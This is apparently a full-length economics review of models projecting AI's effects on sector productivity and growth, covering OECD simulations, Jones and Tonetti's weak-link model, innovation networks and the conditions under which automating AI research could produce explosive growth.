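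Differences in AI adoption explain more of the variation between countries than the mix of sectors does, but adoption also has the sparsest data. The method puts intensive AI use in India at 0.04 per cent of firms. Other surveys suggest that Indian and Chinese firms use AI about 50 per cent more than American ones, which would put intensive use in both countries at 9.3 per cent. Filippucci and colleagues mostly report results for the higher figure. The elasticities make little difference in the medium scenario, because every country gains something and trade patterns shift only slightly.

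### AI as a supplying sector

The OECD studies treat AI as a tool that every sector adopts, and they don't model the firms that supply it. *The macroeconomic implications of the Gen-AI economy* (Guerron Quintana, Mikami and Nosal, 2024) gives those suppliers their own sector. Its model of the American economy has an AI-intensive sector, made up of eight service industries, alongside other services and manufacturing. All three sectors buy the AI sector's services both as ordinary inputs and as marketing. Marketing matters because a firm in this model can sell only as much as its current customers will buy.

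In the October 2024 version, a 10 per cent productivity gain in the AI sector raises GDP by 6 per cent within ten years, although the sector is only 14 per cent of the economy. In the July draft, an 11 per cent gain raised GDP by 7 per cent, and the sector was 10 per cent of the economy. Employment in the AI sector falls by about 5 per cent while the other two sectors hire, because firms benefit from cheaper marketing only if they have more to sell.

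Guerron Quintana and colleagues then switch off parts of the model. In the full version, AI raises long-run GDP by 8 to 9 per cent. With input-output linkages alone the gain is about 4 per cent, and with neither linkages nor the customer list it is 0.9 per cent. Roughly half of the result therefore depends on the assumption that finding customers holds firms back. They chose the 10 per cent gain because it comes close to reproducing a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 7 per cent to world GDP, so the 6 per cent is not an independent forecast. They also set the elasticity between sectors at 1.1 without estimating it, and that value rules out any drag from the Baumol effect.

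*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) also models AI as a service that firms buy, in this case to take over tasks from workers, and assumes that AI lowers the cost of trading across borders. Its most favourable scenario adds 13.2 per cent to world GDP over 15 years, or about 0.8 points a year, which is within the OECD's range despite the very different design.

### Finland

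Kuusi's model of Finland has only three sectors: information and communications technology (ICT), traditional services, and all other industries except farming and forestry. Households in the model decide how much to invest, whereas the OECD studies account for investment by multiplying by 1.5. Using assumptions close to Acemoglu's, Kuusi finds that AI adds 0.14 percentage points to annual GDP growth. This rises to 0.22 if AI saves capital as well as labour, and to 0.44 with more uses of AI and faster adoption.

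Kuusi attributes the gap between 0.14 and Acemoglu's 0.07 partly to investment and partly to input-output linkages, but investment seems to account for nearly all of it. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, and in Kuusi's model labour productivity grows 1.75 to 1.94 times as fast as TFP, so 0.14 points of GDP growth corresponds to 0.07 or 0.08 points of TFP growth. Kuusi finds that linkages roughly double the direct effect, but the model first scales each sector's gain down by labour's share of all costs, including purchased inputs, and weighting by sales then reverses that scaling.

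Finland's services sector gains the most from AI. In the scenario with more uses, AI raises its TFP by 0.29 per cent a year, compared with 0.10 per cent in each of the other two sectors. Productivity growth there has long been slowest in services, so AI would slightly weaken the Baumol effect. The three-sector design makes this result look better than it is, because it averages banks with care homes and so hides any drag that care homes exert on the rest of the services sector.

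Kuusi's most dramatic scenario moves one percentage point of costs from labour to ICT and raises annual growth by 1.28 points. The scenario deserves little weight because, in the type of production function Kuusi uses, the effect of changing cost shares depends on the units used to measure ICT and labour, unless the modeller rescales productivity to compensate. Kuusi also notes that there is little evidence so far of lasting changes in these shares.

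### Limits built into the formula

Even if AI could help with every task and every firm used it, the three-number formula would give each sector a TFP gain of only 30 per cent. Allowing for investment, that is less than 4 per cent a year for a decade. The formula covers workers who do their tasks faster with AI's help, but not tasks that would no longer need a worker.

The task ratings add a second limit because they describe the language models of 2023. Abilities that models have gained since then count only if the broader measure included them. The OECD's main projections also leave out robots, which is largely why construction and farming come last.

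Borrowed adoption paths could be too slow or too fast. AI use among businesses grew by about 50 per cent between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States, and Filippucci and colleagues calculate that continuing at that pace would bring adoption to about 60 per cent in ten years, the level in their fast scenario. But a firm may use AI for years before it reorganises its work around it.

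Chips and electricity hardly appear in the simulations. *AI Meets Trade* leaves out the cost of producing AI and any shortage of power, and it assumes that competition makes AI developers pass their gains on to users as lower prices. If developers kept prices high or data centres could not get electricity, the sectors at the top of the list would gain less.

The largest omission from these models is research. AI raises the level of productivity while firms adopt it, and then growth returns to roughly its old rate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) shows this most clearly because it looks further ahead. It projects that AI will add 1.5 per cent to American GDP by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075, but that the boost to growth will peak in the early 2030s and then fade to less than 0.04 percentage points a year. The models have no counterpart to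 the gains that Bontadini and colleagues find in the part of the economy that produces innovations. Kuusi added research spending to an earlier version of the Finnish model and got similar results, but that work predates generative AI, so it could not test what happens when AI does some of the research.

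## Growth models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Growth models include research, which most of the AI simulations leave out, but they give much less detail about how sectors are connected. In many recent growth models, the slowest tasks limit both production and research.

Michael Kremer built a model of this kind in 1993, inspired partly by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI and argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) pointed out that people who expected scarce inputs to prevent explosive growth had rarely calculated how much growth those inputs would still allow.

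### What free software would be worth

Suppose 20 of an economy's 100 workers make some input, the other 80 do everything else, and firms use the two in fixed proportions. If the input becomes free, the 20 can move to the other work. Output then rises by 25 per cent (100/80), and more of the free input will not raise it further. In general, when tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, output rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country just 2 per cent richer.

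The ceiling is higher if firms can substitute the free input for others. Growth economists usually write the weak-link production function as

output = [sum over tasks of (cost share × task output^((σ − 1)/σ))]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and each task's output is relative to its starting level. When σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative. As a task's output goes to infinity, its term therefore falls to zero and the terms for the other tasks determine the total. If the output of those other tasks stays the same, the ceiling is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is the formula Jones and Tonetti use. If the people and machines that made the free input move to the remaining tasks and are equally productive there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s).

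| Elasticity | Software (2%), freed inputs idle | Software (2%), freed inputs move | Sector at 20%, freed inputs idle | Sector at 20%, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0 | +2.0% | 0 | +25% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +2.9% | +10% | +38% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +4.1% | +25% | +56% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +8.4% | +95% | +144% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Free software would add little to GDP at any elasticity well below one. For larger sectors, the gain again depends heavily on whether the freed workers find other work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that office and other cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. They calculate that GDP would rise by a little under a fifth if machines did all of it at no cost, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and no change in the output of other tasks. If the displaced workers became equally productive nurses, electricians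 and builders, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent. Jones's published essay has a similar example in which replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

If production needs tasks in fixed proportions and the inputs freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, output doubles when half of all costs disappear, rises twentyfold when 95 per cent disappear, and rises a hundredfold at 99 per cent. An economy can therefore automate most of its work without growing spectacularly, and then grow very fast as it automates the last tasks.

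### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. New technology brings new ways of doing the same tasks. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Firms choose whichever method is cheaper, so a machine that rents for half a worker's wage takes over a task once it can do more than half as much as the worker.

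At that moment the two methods cost the same, so in this model the whole benefit comes afterwards, from the faster improvement of machines. This gives a simple equation:

TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of costs × (machines' productivity growth − people's)

The common part covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better management. Official statistics give TFP growth and capital's share of costs, but they do not separate the productivity of machines from that of people within a task. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

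They first had it list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that the industry did in 1950 as well as today. They then asked it what percentage of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers, weighting every task equally. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

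Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Between 1950 and 2023, labour's measured contribution to output per worker grew by 2.3 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this concentration explains 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, of that growth, which leaves −0.1 points for the growth common to all tasks. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so machines must account for slightly more than all of it. Since capital made up 35 per cent of costs, machines' productivity must have grown about 3.6 points a year faster than people's. Across the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also studied, the gap is at least 3.2 points.

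The statistics already exclude gains from education, which helps explain why they show people barely improving. To illustrate, Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

They call these gaps lower bounds because they assume that firms tend to automate tasks that take a lot of labour. That assumption fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. If firms had mostly automated tasks that took little labour, the true gaps could be smaller.

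The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger worry. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their results. The instructions printed for the car industry refer to the share of farms that had automated a task, apparently a leftover from the farming version. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1. The gap was also larger in the January draft, at least 5 points. It is plausible on other grounds that automation contributed a lot to past growth, but the estimated size of that contribution depends on a measure that nobody has yet checked against an independent count.

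### Stopping the clock in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also find that American private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth up to 2023 if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

The loss is so large because machines that keep improving at a fixed set of tasks account for less and less of total cost. In the calculation, capital's share of income falls from a third to almost nothing, whereas it actually rose to 42 per cent. The estimated loss is 57 per cent of the growth with an elasticity of 0.1, and more than all of it with an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines would have improved just as quickly if firms had been unable to use them for new tasks. That is unlikely, because inventors would have had less reason to improve them.

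### Which sectors are the weak links

The same accounts for single industries show different reasons for slow or fast growth.

| Industry | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Farming | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
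| Cars | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

*Private business covers 1950–2023 and farming 1950–2021. The others cover 1987–2017. The last two columns are lower bounds.*

Retail's machines improved 8.5 percentage points a year faster than its workers did. But people still did about half the tasks and capital made up only a fifth of costs, so better machines had little effect on the sector as a whole, and its total factor productivity grew no faster than car making's. In farming, machines' lead over workers grew more slowly, but capital made up 57 per cent of costs, so improvements in machinery reached more of the work, and farming has long since stopped being a weak link in American growth.

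Most of the computer industry's growth came from sources other than automation. About 9 of the 12.8 points come from growth common to all tasks, which includes better product quality. Stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced the industry's growth by only a fifth.

TFP grew faster in all five industries than in private business as a whole. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that the slowest sectors are among those Jones and Tonetti did not study. Their examples of tasks that people will probably keep doing for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. AI acceleration would therefore probably reach its limits in health care, construction and education before it did in retail or car making.

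Weak links also earn high returns because they are scarce. Jones's examples include radiologists and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. A taxi driver's wages would fall, by contrast, if a machine can do the whole job. Computers are plentiful, and their share of value added has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the end of the 1990s boom to 3 per cent now.

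### Two futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let research make both machines and people more productive, but machines much more so. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of production. More ideas therefore lead to better machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. The weak links and diminishing returns to research slow this loop. Diminishing returns mean that each further advance takes more research effort than the last. In the model, when the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

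The model has three versions. In the first, machines can eventually do every task. In the second, 3 per cent of tasks always need people. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The model is also run at two speeds.

If machines keep improving as they did across American private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. Whether machines can eventually do everything makes no visible difference for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they can. If they cannot, it falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks.

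If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026 give 13 per cent growth in 2040 in this case and hardly change the slower case. Infinite income is a result of the equations, which leave out land, energy and raw materials. The Conversable Economist blog notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change could also hold growth back.

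One number largely determines which of these futures the model produces. When the economy grows by 1 per cent, it can afford more research, which eventually raises output per person by some percentage, Φ. If Φ is below one, each round of growth sets off a smaller one and growth settles down. If it is above one, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti relate it to things they can measure:

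Φ ≈ (people's productivity growth + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With the private business figures, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. With the computer industry's rate of automation, it is about 2. The model's precise values are 0.95 and 2.06.

In a simple equation with Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2 per cent, growth would become infinite in about 23 years. In the full model this takes about 40 years because firms first have to automate the remaining weak links.

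The private business figure is so close to one that small changes in it determine the model's long-run results. In the January draft, the same exercise gave a value above one, and growth rose to at least 5 per cent in every scenario. In March the value was just below one. The projected gain in income by 2060 changed much less, falling from 19 to 13 per cent. The slow start is therefore a more robust result than anything the model implies for the next century.

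### Objections to the pace

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the structure of the model but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because of robots. The blog's author expects machines to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. Energy would then be a more likely constraint. The post also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can learn many kinds of task.

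If people did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023 and only 1 per cent in 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining human tasks every year. That is far above the historical average of 1.7 per cent a year and the computer industry's 4.2 per cent. To reach 1 per cent, firms would have to buy and install the machines by 2030, so it would not be enough for machines to be capable of the work by then.

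Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, every idea improves machines at all tasks together, whereas firms have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task is holding them back. If elderly care becomes the main constraint, a care robot becomes extremely valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this objection some support. In its model, machines improve at a task by collecting data on it, and when tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks where data are scarce. Machines catch up at the lagging tasks, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

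Coey also objects that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI speeding up its own improvement, which Tom Davidson and others have modelled. AI might also make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The diminishing returns that Jones and Tonetti infer from the past would then be too steep.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that companies can multiply by investing. Machines in the model can already replace people at any task where they are good enough, so digital workers would change the result only if they were good at more tasks than those machines or improved faster. Coey's point about tasks that people and AI do together is stronger. In the model, better computers don't make workers more skilled at tasks that only people do. But if AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster at the hardest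 part of the job, the weak link improves, and growth speeds up without a machine taking over the task.

### Objections to the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, which their own elasticity excludes. The fall in computers' share of income also suggests a value below one.

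The model is sensitive to these estimates, which come from changes much smaller than the ones AI might bring. In the rough formula for Φ, increasing the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the private business value from about 1 to 1.3, which is enough for an eventual explosion even if automation doesn't speed up.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *AI and Scale* that how easily computer vision replaces labour depends on the scale of the task, which is a reason to doubt that any single number for AI's ability to replace labour will hold. Training an AI model for a task is a fixed cost, so AI has the advantage where that cost can be spread over a lot of the same work. A large retailer may therefore automate checking its shelves well before a corner shop does. Cheaper training would widen the range of tasks worth automating, but small and unusual jobs, which are common in building repair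 and care, would still be automated late.

### The economists' answer

Jones and Tonetti have partly answered the objection about pace. The January draft that Coey criticised had only the historical calibration, and the March version added one based on computers. They describe the two as extremes and think the real transition will probably fall between them. People who expect general-purpose robots by 2030 would not accept the faster one as an extreme, because it automates tasks at only about 4 per cent a year. But even when the model applies the fastest record of any industry studied to the whole economy, the explosion is still decades away.

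They also argue that earlier technologies spread slowly even after they worked. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but warns that weak links may bring some of the risks sooner while delaying the benefits.

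Coey concedes that it is far easier to suggest extensions than to build them. Bayesian Investor expects that the model would produce much faster growth under the blog's own assumptions, but does not report running it. The critics have good reasons to think the historical rate of automation understates how fast AI will automate tasks, but they have not yet offered a measured rate to replace it. A count of the tasks that firms have handed to machines since 2023, especially in care, construction and education, would be more useful evidence.

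## Research on software, chips and science as a source of faster growth

Advances in some fields help research elsewhere far more than advances in others do. Economists describe these links as an innovation network, which shows how much advances in one field raise the productivity of research in another. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out these differences because it adds all research to a single stock of ideas, so a discovery in chip design helps later research no more than a discovery in dementia care does.

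Liu and Ma built a worldwide network from more than 36 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They sorted these into 131 fields and measured how much one field relies on another by the share of its citations that go to that other field. To check that citations reflect real help, they used tax changes that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. When these changes led a field to produce more inventions, the fields that cite it went on to produce more too, but the fields it cites did not.

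### Fields that feed the most others

A field is central if many others build on it, especially other central ones. Suppose there are only two fields, chips and software. Chip researchers draw 80 per cent on earlier chip research and 20 per cent on software research, while software researchers draw equally on both. Chips then have a centrality of 71 per cent and software 29 per cent, because 0.8 × 71 + 0.5 × 29 gives about 71 again. In Liu and Ma's model, these are also the shares of research effort that make the economy grow fastest in the long run. A government that also cared about the near future would shift some effort towards research on the goods households buy most.

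Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central fields in the patent data. The network of research links between fields only weakly resembles the input-output table, so a sector can have a small Domar weight (its sales relative to GDP), as American chip factories do, and still do research that helps many others.

Liu and Ma find that the United States does too little research in the patent class closest to semiconductors. The best allocation of research across all fields would be worth about 8 per cent more consumption every year. An earlier version of the study estimated a much larger gain just from matching Japan's allocation, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

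People do all the research in this model. If AI does some of it, better chips and software also add to the number of researchers.

### Two feedback loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a model with that possibility. They divide research into software, chips and everything else. Software research gets more work out of each calculation, chip research gets more calculations out of each dollar, and other research raises TFP across the economy. The size of the AI workforce is therefore

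AI workforce = spending on computing × calculations per dollar × work per calculation

Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent while the number of people stays the same. If AI does a share fS of the work in software research, effort in that field rises by fS per cent. Software eventually improves by fS/βS per cent, where βS measures how strongly diminishing returns affect the field. Chips likewise improve by fH/βH per cent. Both improvements enlarge the AI workforce again, which is the technological loop.

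In the economic loop, AI also does a share fY of the work of producing goods and services, which raises output by fY per cent. Its work in other research raises output by a further fA/((1 − α)βA) per cent, where 1 − α is labour's share of income. Dividing by this share allows for the extra machines that firms buy as output grows. If spending on computing keeps up with output, the AI workforce grows by the same percentages.

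Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, if the four effects together exceed the 1 per cent that set them off:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | AI's share of the work in producing goods and services | varies |
| fS, fH, fA | AI's share of the work in software, chip and other research | varies |
| βS | Diminishing returns in software research | 1 |
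| βH | Diminishing returns in chip research | 0.2 |
| βA | Diminishing returns in other research | 3.1 |
| 1 − α | Labour's share of income | about 0.6 |

When the stock of ideas in a field doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^β times as much research effort. That is 15 per cent more in chips, twice as much in software and nearly nine times as much in other research.

### How much automation would be enough

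With these values, the condition becomes fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1.

| Where AI does the work | Share it must do for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Production and all research | just over 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | just over 20% |
| Software research only | 100% only reaches the edge |
| Other research only | 100% is not enough |

Chip research does the most to speed up growth because its returns diminish slowly. A lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually improves chips by 5 per cent, software by 1 per cent and general technology by about a third of 1 per cent. Better chips also increase the amount of AI labour available for every other task, including software research.

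Fully automating software research brings the sum to exactly one, at which point AI improves at a steady rate. A little automation elsewhere then makes it accelerate. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues match to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in the other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. If the 5 per cent covers chips, other research and production, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 1.33, with chips accounting for most of the excess over one. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated and does not predict when companies will achieve this.

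The condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between research tasks, so AI's share of research costs stays the same however far its price falls. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI's share starts at 20 per cent, a hundredfold fall in its price cuts that share to about 2 per cent. The loop then weakens as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

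As AI automates research tasks, people concentrate on those that remain, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, total research effort could grow by about 20 per cent a year without any more people, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. For growth to keep accelerating, however, the pace of automation has to rise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly they will limit progress.

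The six-year date should not be taken literally either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the time for one round of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chip factories take years to build, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a leading AI model can take three months or more. If each new generation of chips took two years and multiplied performance first by 2, then by 4, 8, 16 and 32, chips would be about 33,000 times as good after ten years, a very large but finite gain. The date is better read as a sign that something outside the equations would have to slow growth before then.

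### Doubts about the software estimate

A βS of one puts software research exactly at the threshold, so a modest error would change the conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same value by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing it needs to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives the "return to research", 1/βS, which is therefore one.

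But estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to ten times a year for the whole development process. If effort triples each year, these figures imply returns of 0.4 and 2.1. At 0.4, fully automating software research would produce a burst of progress that fades. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the return are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

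The computing needed for experiments is the most likely obstacle. In 2024, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Replacing every human researcher with AI would not supply the chips for those experiments. If salaries made up a third of research costs and computing for experiments the rest, fully automating the researchers' work would give an fS of about one third instead of one.

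More efficient software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing, which could remove this limit, but only if they can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which is some evidence that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this happened because companies expected to have more computing each year and so looked for methods that work at large scale. If so, companies might find good methods for small models once they had a reason to look.

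AI may also help with only some parts of software research. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no computing. The whole process becomes about twice as efficient, then progress stalls until AI can improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also distinguish skill at improving algorithms from the broader skills that raise output elsewhere. The software loop could speed up AI's progress on tasks with quick, clear tests, such as coding and mathematics, but do much less for a hospital or a builder.

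### What Moore's law can show

The case for chip research depends on its very low βH, which is estimated from the history of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew about 7 per cent a year over some four decades, while transistor density grew about 35 per cent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a βH of 0.2.

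This calculation probably understates how much effort the research needed. Chip designers have used computers for decades to simulate and lay out circuits, and those computers improved along with the chips. If computing supplied a fifth of the effective effort and grew by 35 per cent a year, total effort grew by about 12 per cent a year, which makes βH about 0.35. Chip research alone would then need to be 35 per cent automated instead of 20 per cent.

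Under this condition, growth should already have become explosive if computers did a fifth of the work of chip research, but it has not. The most likely reasons are that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one, which keeps computers' share of the work small, and that βH is higher than 0.2.

Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of what AI developers need, which is cheap calculations and fast memory. The researcher figures also leave out the factories. Better chip designs enlarge the AI workforce only after manufacturers have built the equipment to make them, whereas a software improvement can go back into research almost at once. Automated chip research may therefore have the largest effect in the long run but be slow to produce it.

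If βH were one, the same as for software, the required level of automation in every sector would be about 28 per cent instead of 13 per cent. Chip research would lose its special position, but feedback between sectors would still lower the amount of automation each one needs.

### Steps in science that resist automation

Research outside computing has stronger diminishing returns, and much of it depends on physical work in laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) studies how this work limits progress. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI did some of them infinitely well. He reaches a similar view to Charles Jones, a different economist, whose weak-link models are also discussed in this report.

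The ceiling on how much progress can speed up is the same as for free software when the freed inputs move to other work. At an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1/r², where r is the share of the budget that went to tasks AI has not taken over. About a third of research spending goes to machines, buildings and materials, and the other two thirds goes to researchers.

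| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | r | Most that progress can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 5/6 | 1.4 times |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of the non-human tasks and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Half of the non-human tasks and 90% of researchers' tasks | 7/30 | 18 times |
| All of the non-human tasks and 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

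The difference between the last two rows is the cost of equipment, materials and buildings that AI cannot replace. A field that is almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, can approach the last row. Benjamin Jones expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. He defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. By this calculation, AI would have to take over about half of researchers' tasks to do that, however intelligent it is.

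Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the elasticity for hundreds of fields of science and invention. They found values below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. They compared teams of different people, so the result may not carry over to machines.

The San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk, gives examples of past tools that sped up one step of research. Statistical software can do in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet Jones sees no sign that economics now advances ten times as fast. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, work that earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. To turn a shape into a cancer drug, researchers still have to learn how the protein behaves in a cell, find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound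 in cells, animals and people.

Each of these tools took over one kind of task, so they are a weak guide to the effects of AI that can do many. The table accounts for this, with gains that become very large once AI does most of what researchers do. The lasting limit would then be tests that take a fixed amount of time, such as trials that follow patients for years.

AI could also help by searching more widely than people can. Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge grows, each scientist can master a smaller share of it. Papers in which researchers move far from their earlier work tend to have less impact, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. GNoME, a DeepMind system trained on known stable materials, proposed about ten times as many new ones. Researchers still have to make these materials and test whether they are useful.

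Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They measure scientific productivity as the product of productivity at each stage, so a tenfold gain in design makes science ten times as productive. Under Benjamin Jones's assumptions, the same gain would speed up progress by only 45 per cent if design took a quarter of the budget. Agrawal and colleagues also expect slow stages to limit overall progress, but their formula makes this limit much milder.

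They also assume that human judgement will remain necessary for about ten years, especially where data are scarce. That is already in doubt in AI research. Anthropic compared people's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its own models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. AI research gives unusually quick feedback, so the result may not apply to fields such as ecology.

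### Measured effects in 2025 and 2026

AI companies publish the figures that bear most directly on fS. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not mean proportionally more progress, because AI makes code easier to write.

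Measured gains in productivity are smaller and less certain. A 2025 experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a METR survey the following year, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. People judge their own speed poorly, but the gains have probably grown over time. In tests of optimisation, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for the task. They still fail many hard debugging problems, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 could not solve some that took experienced researchers hours or days.

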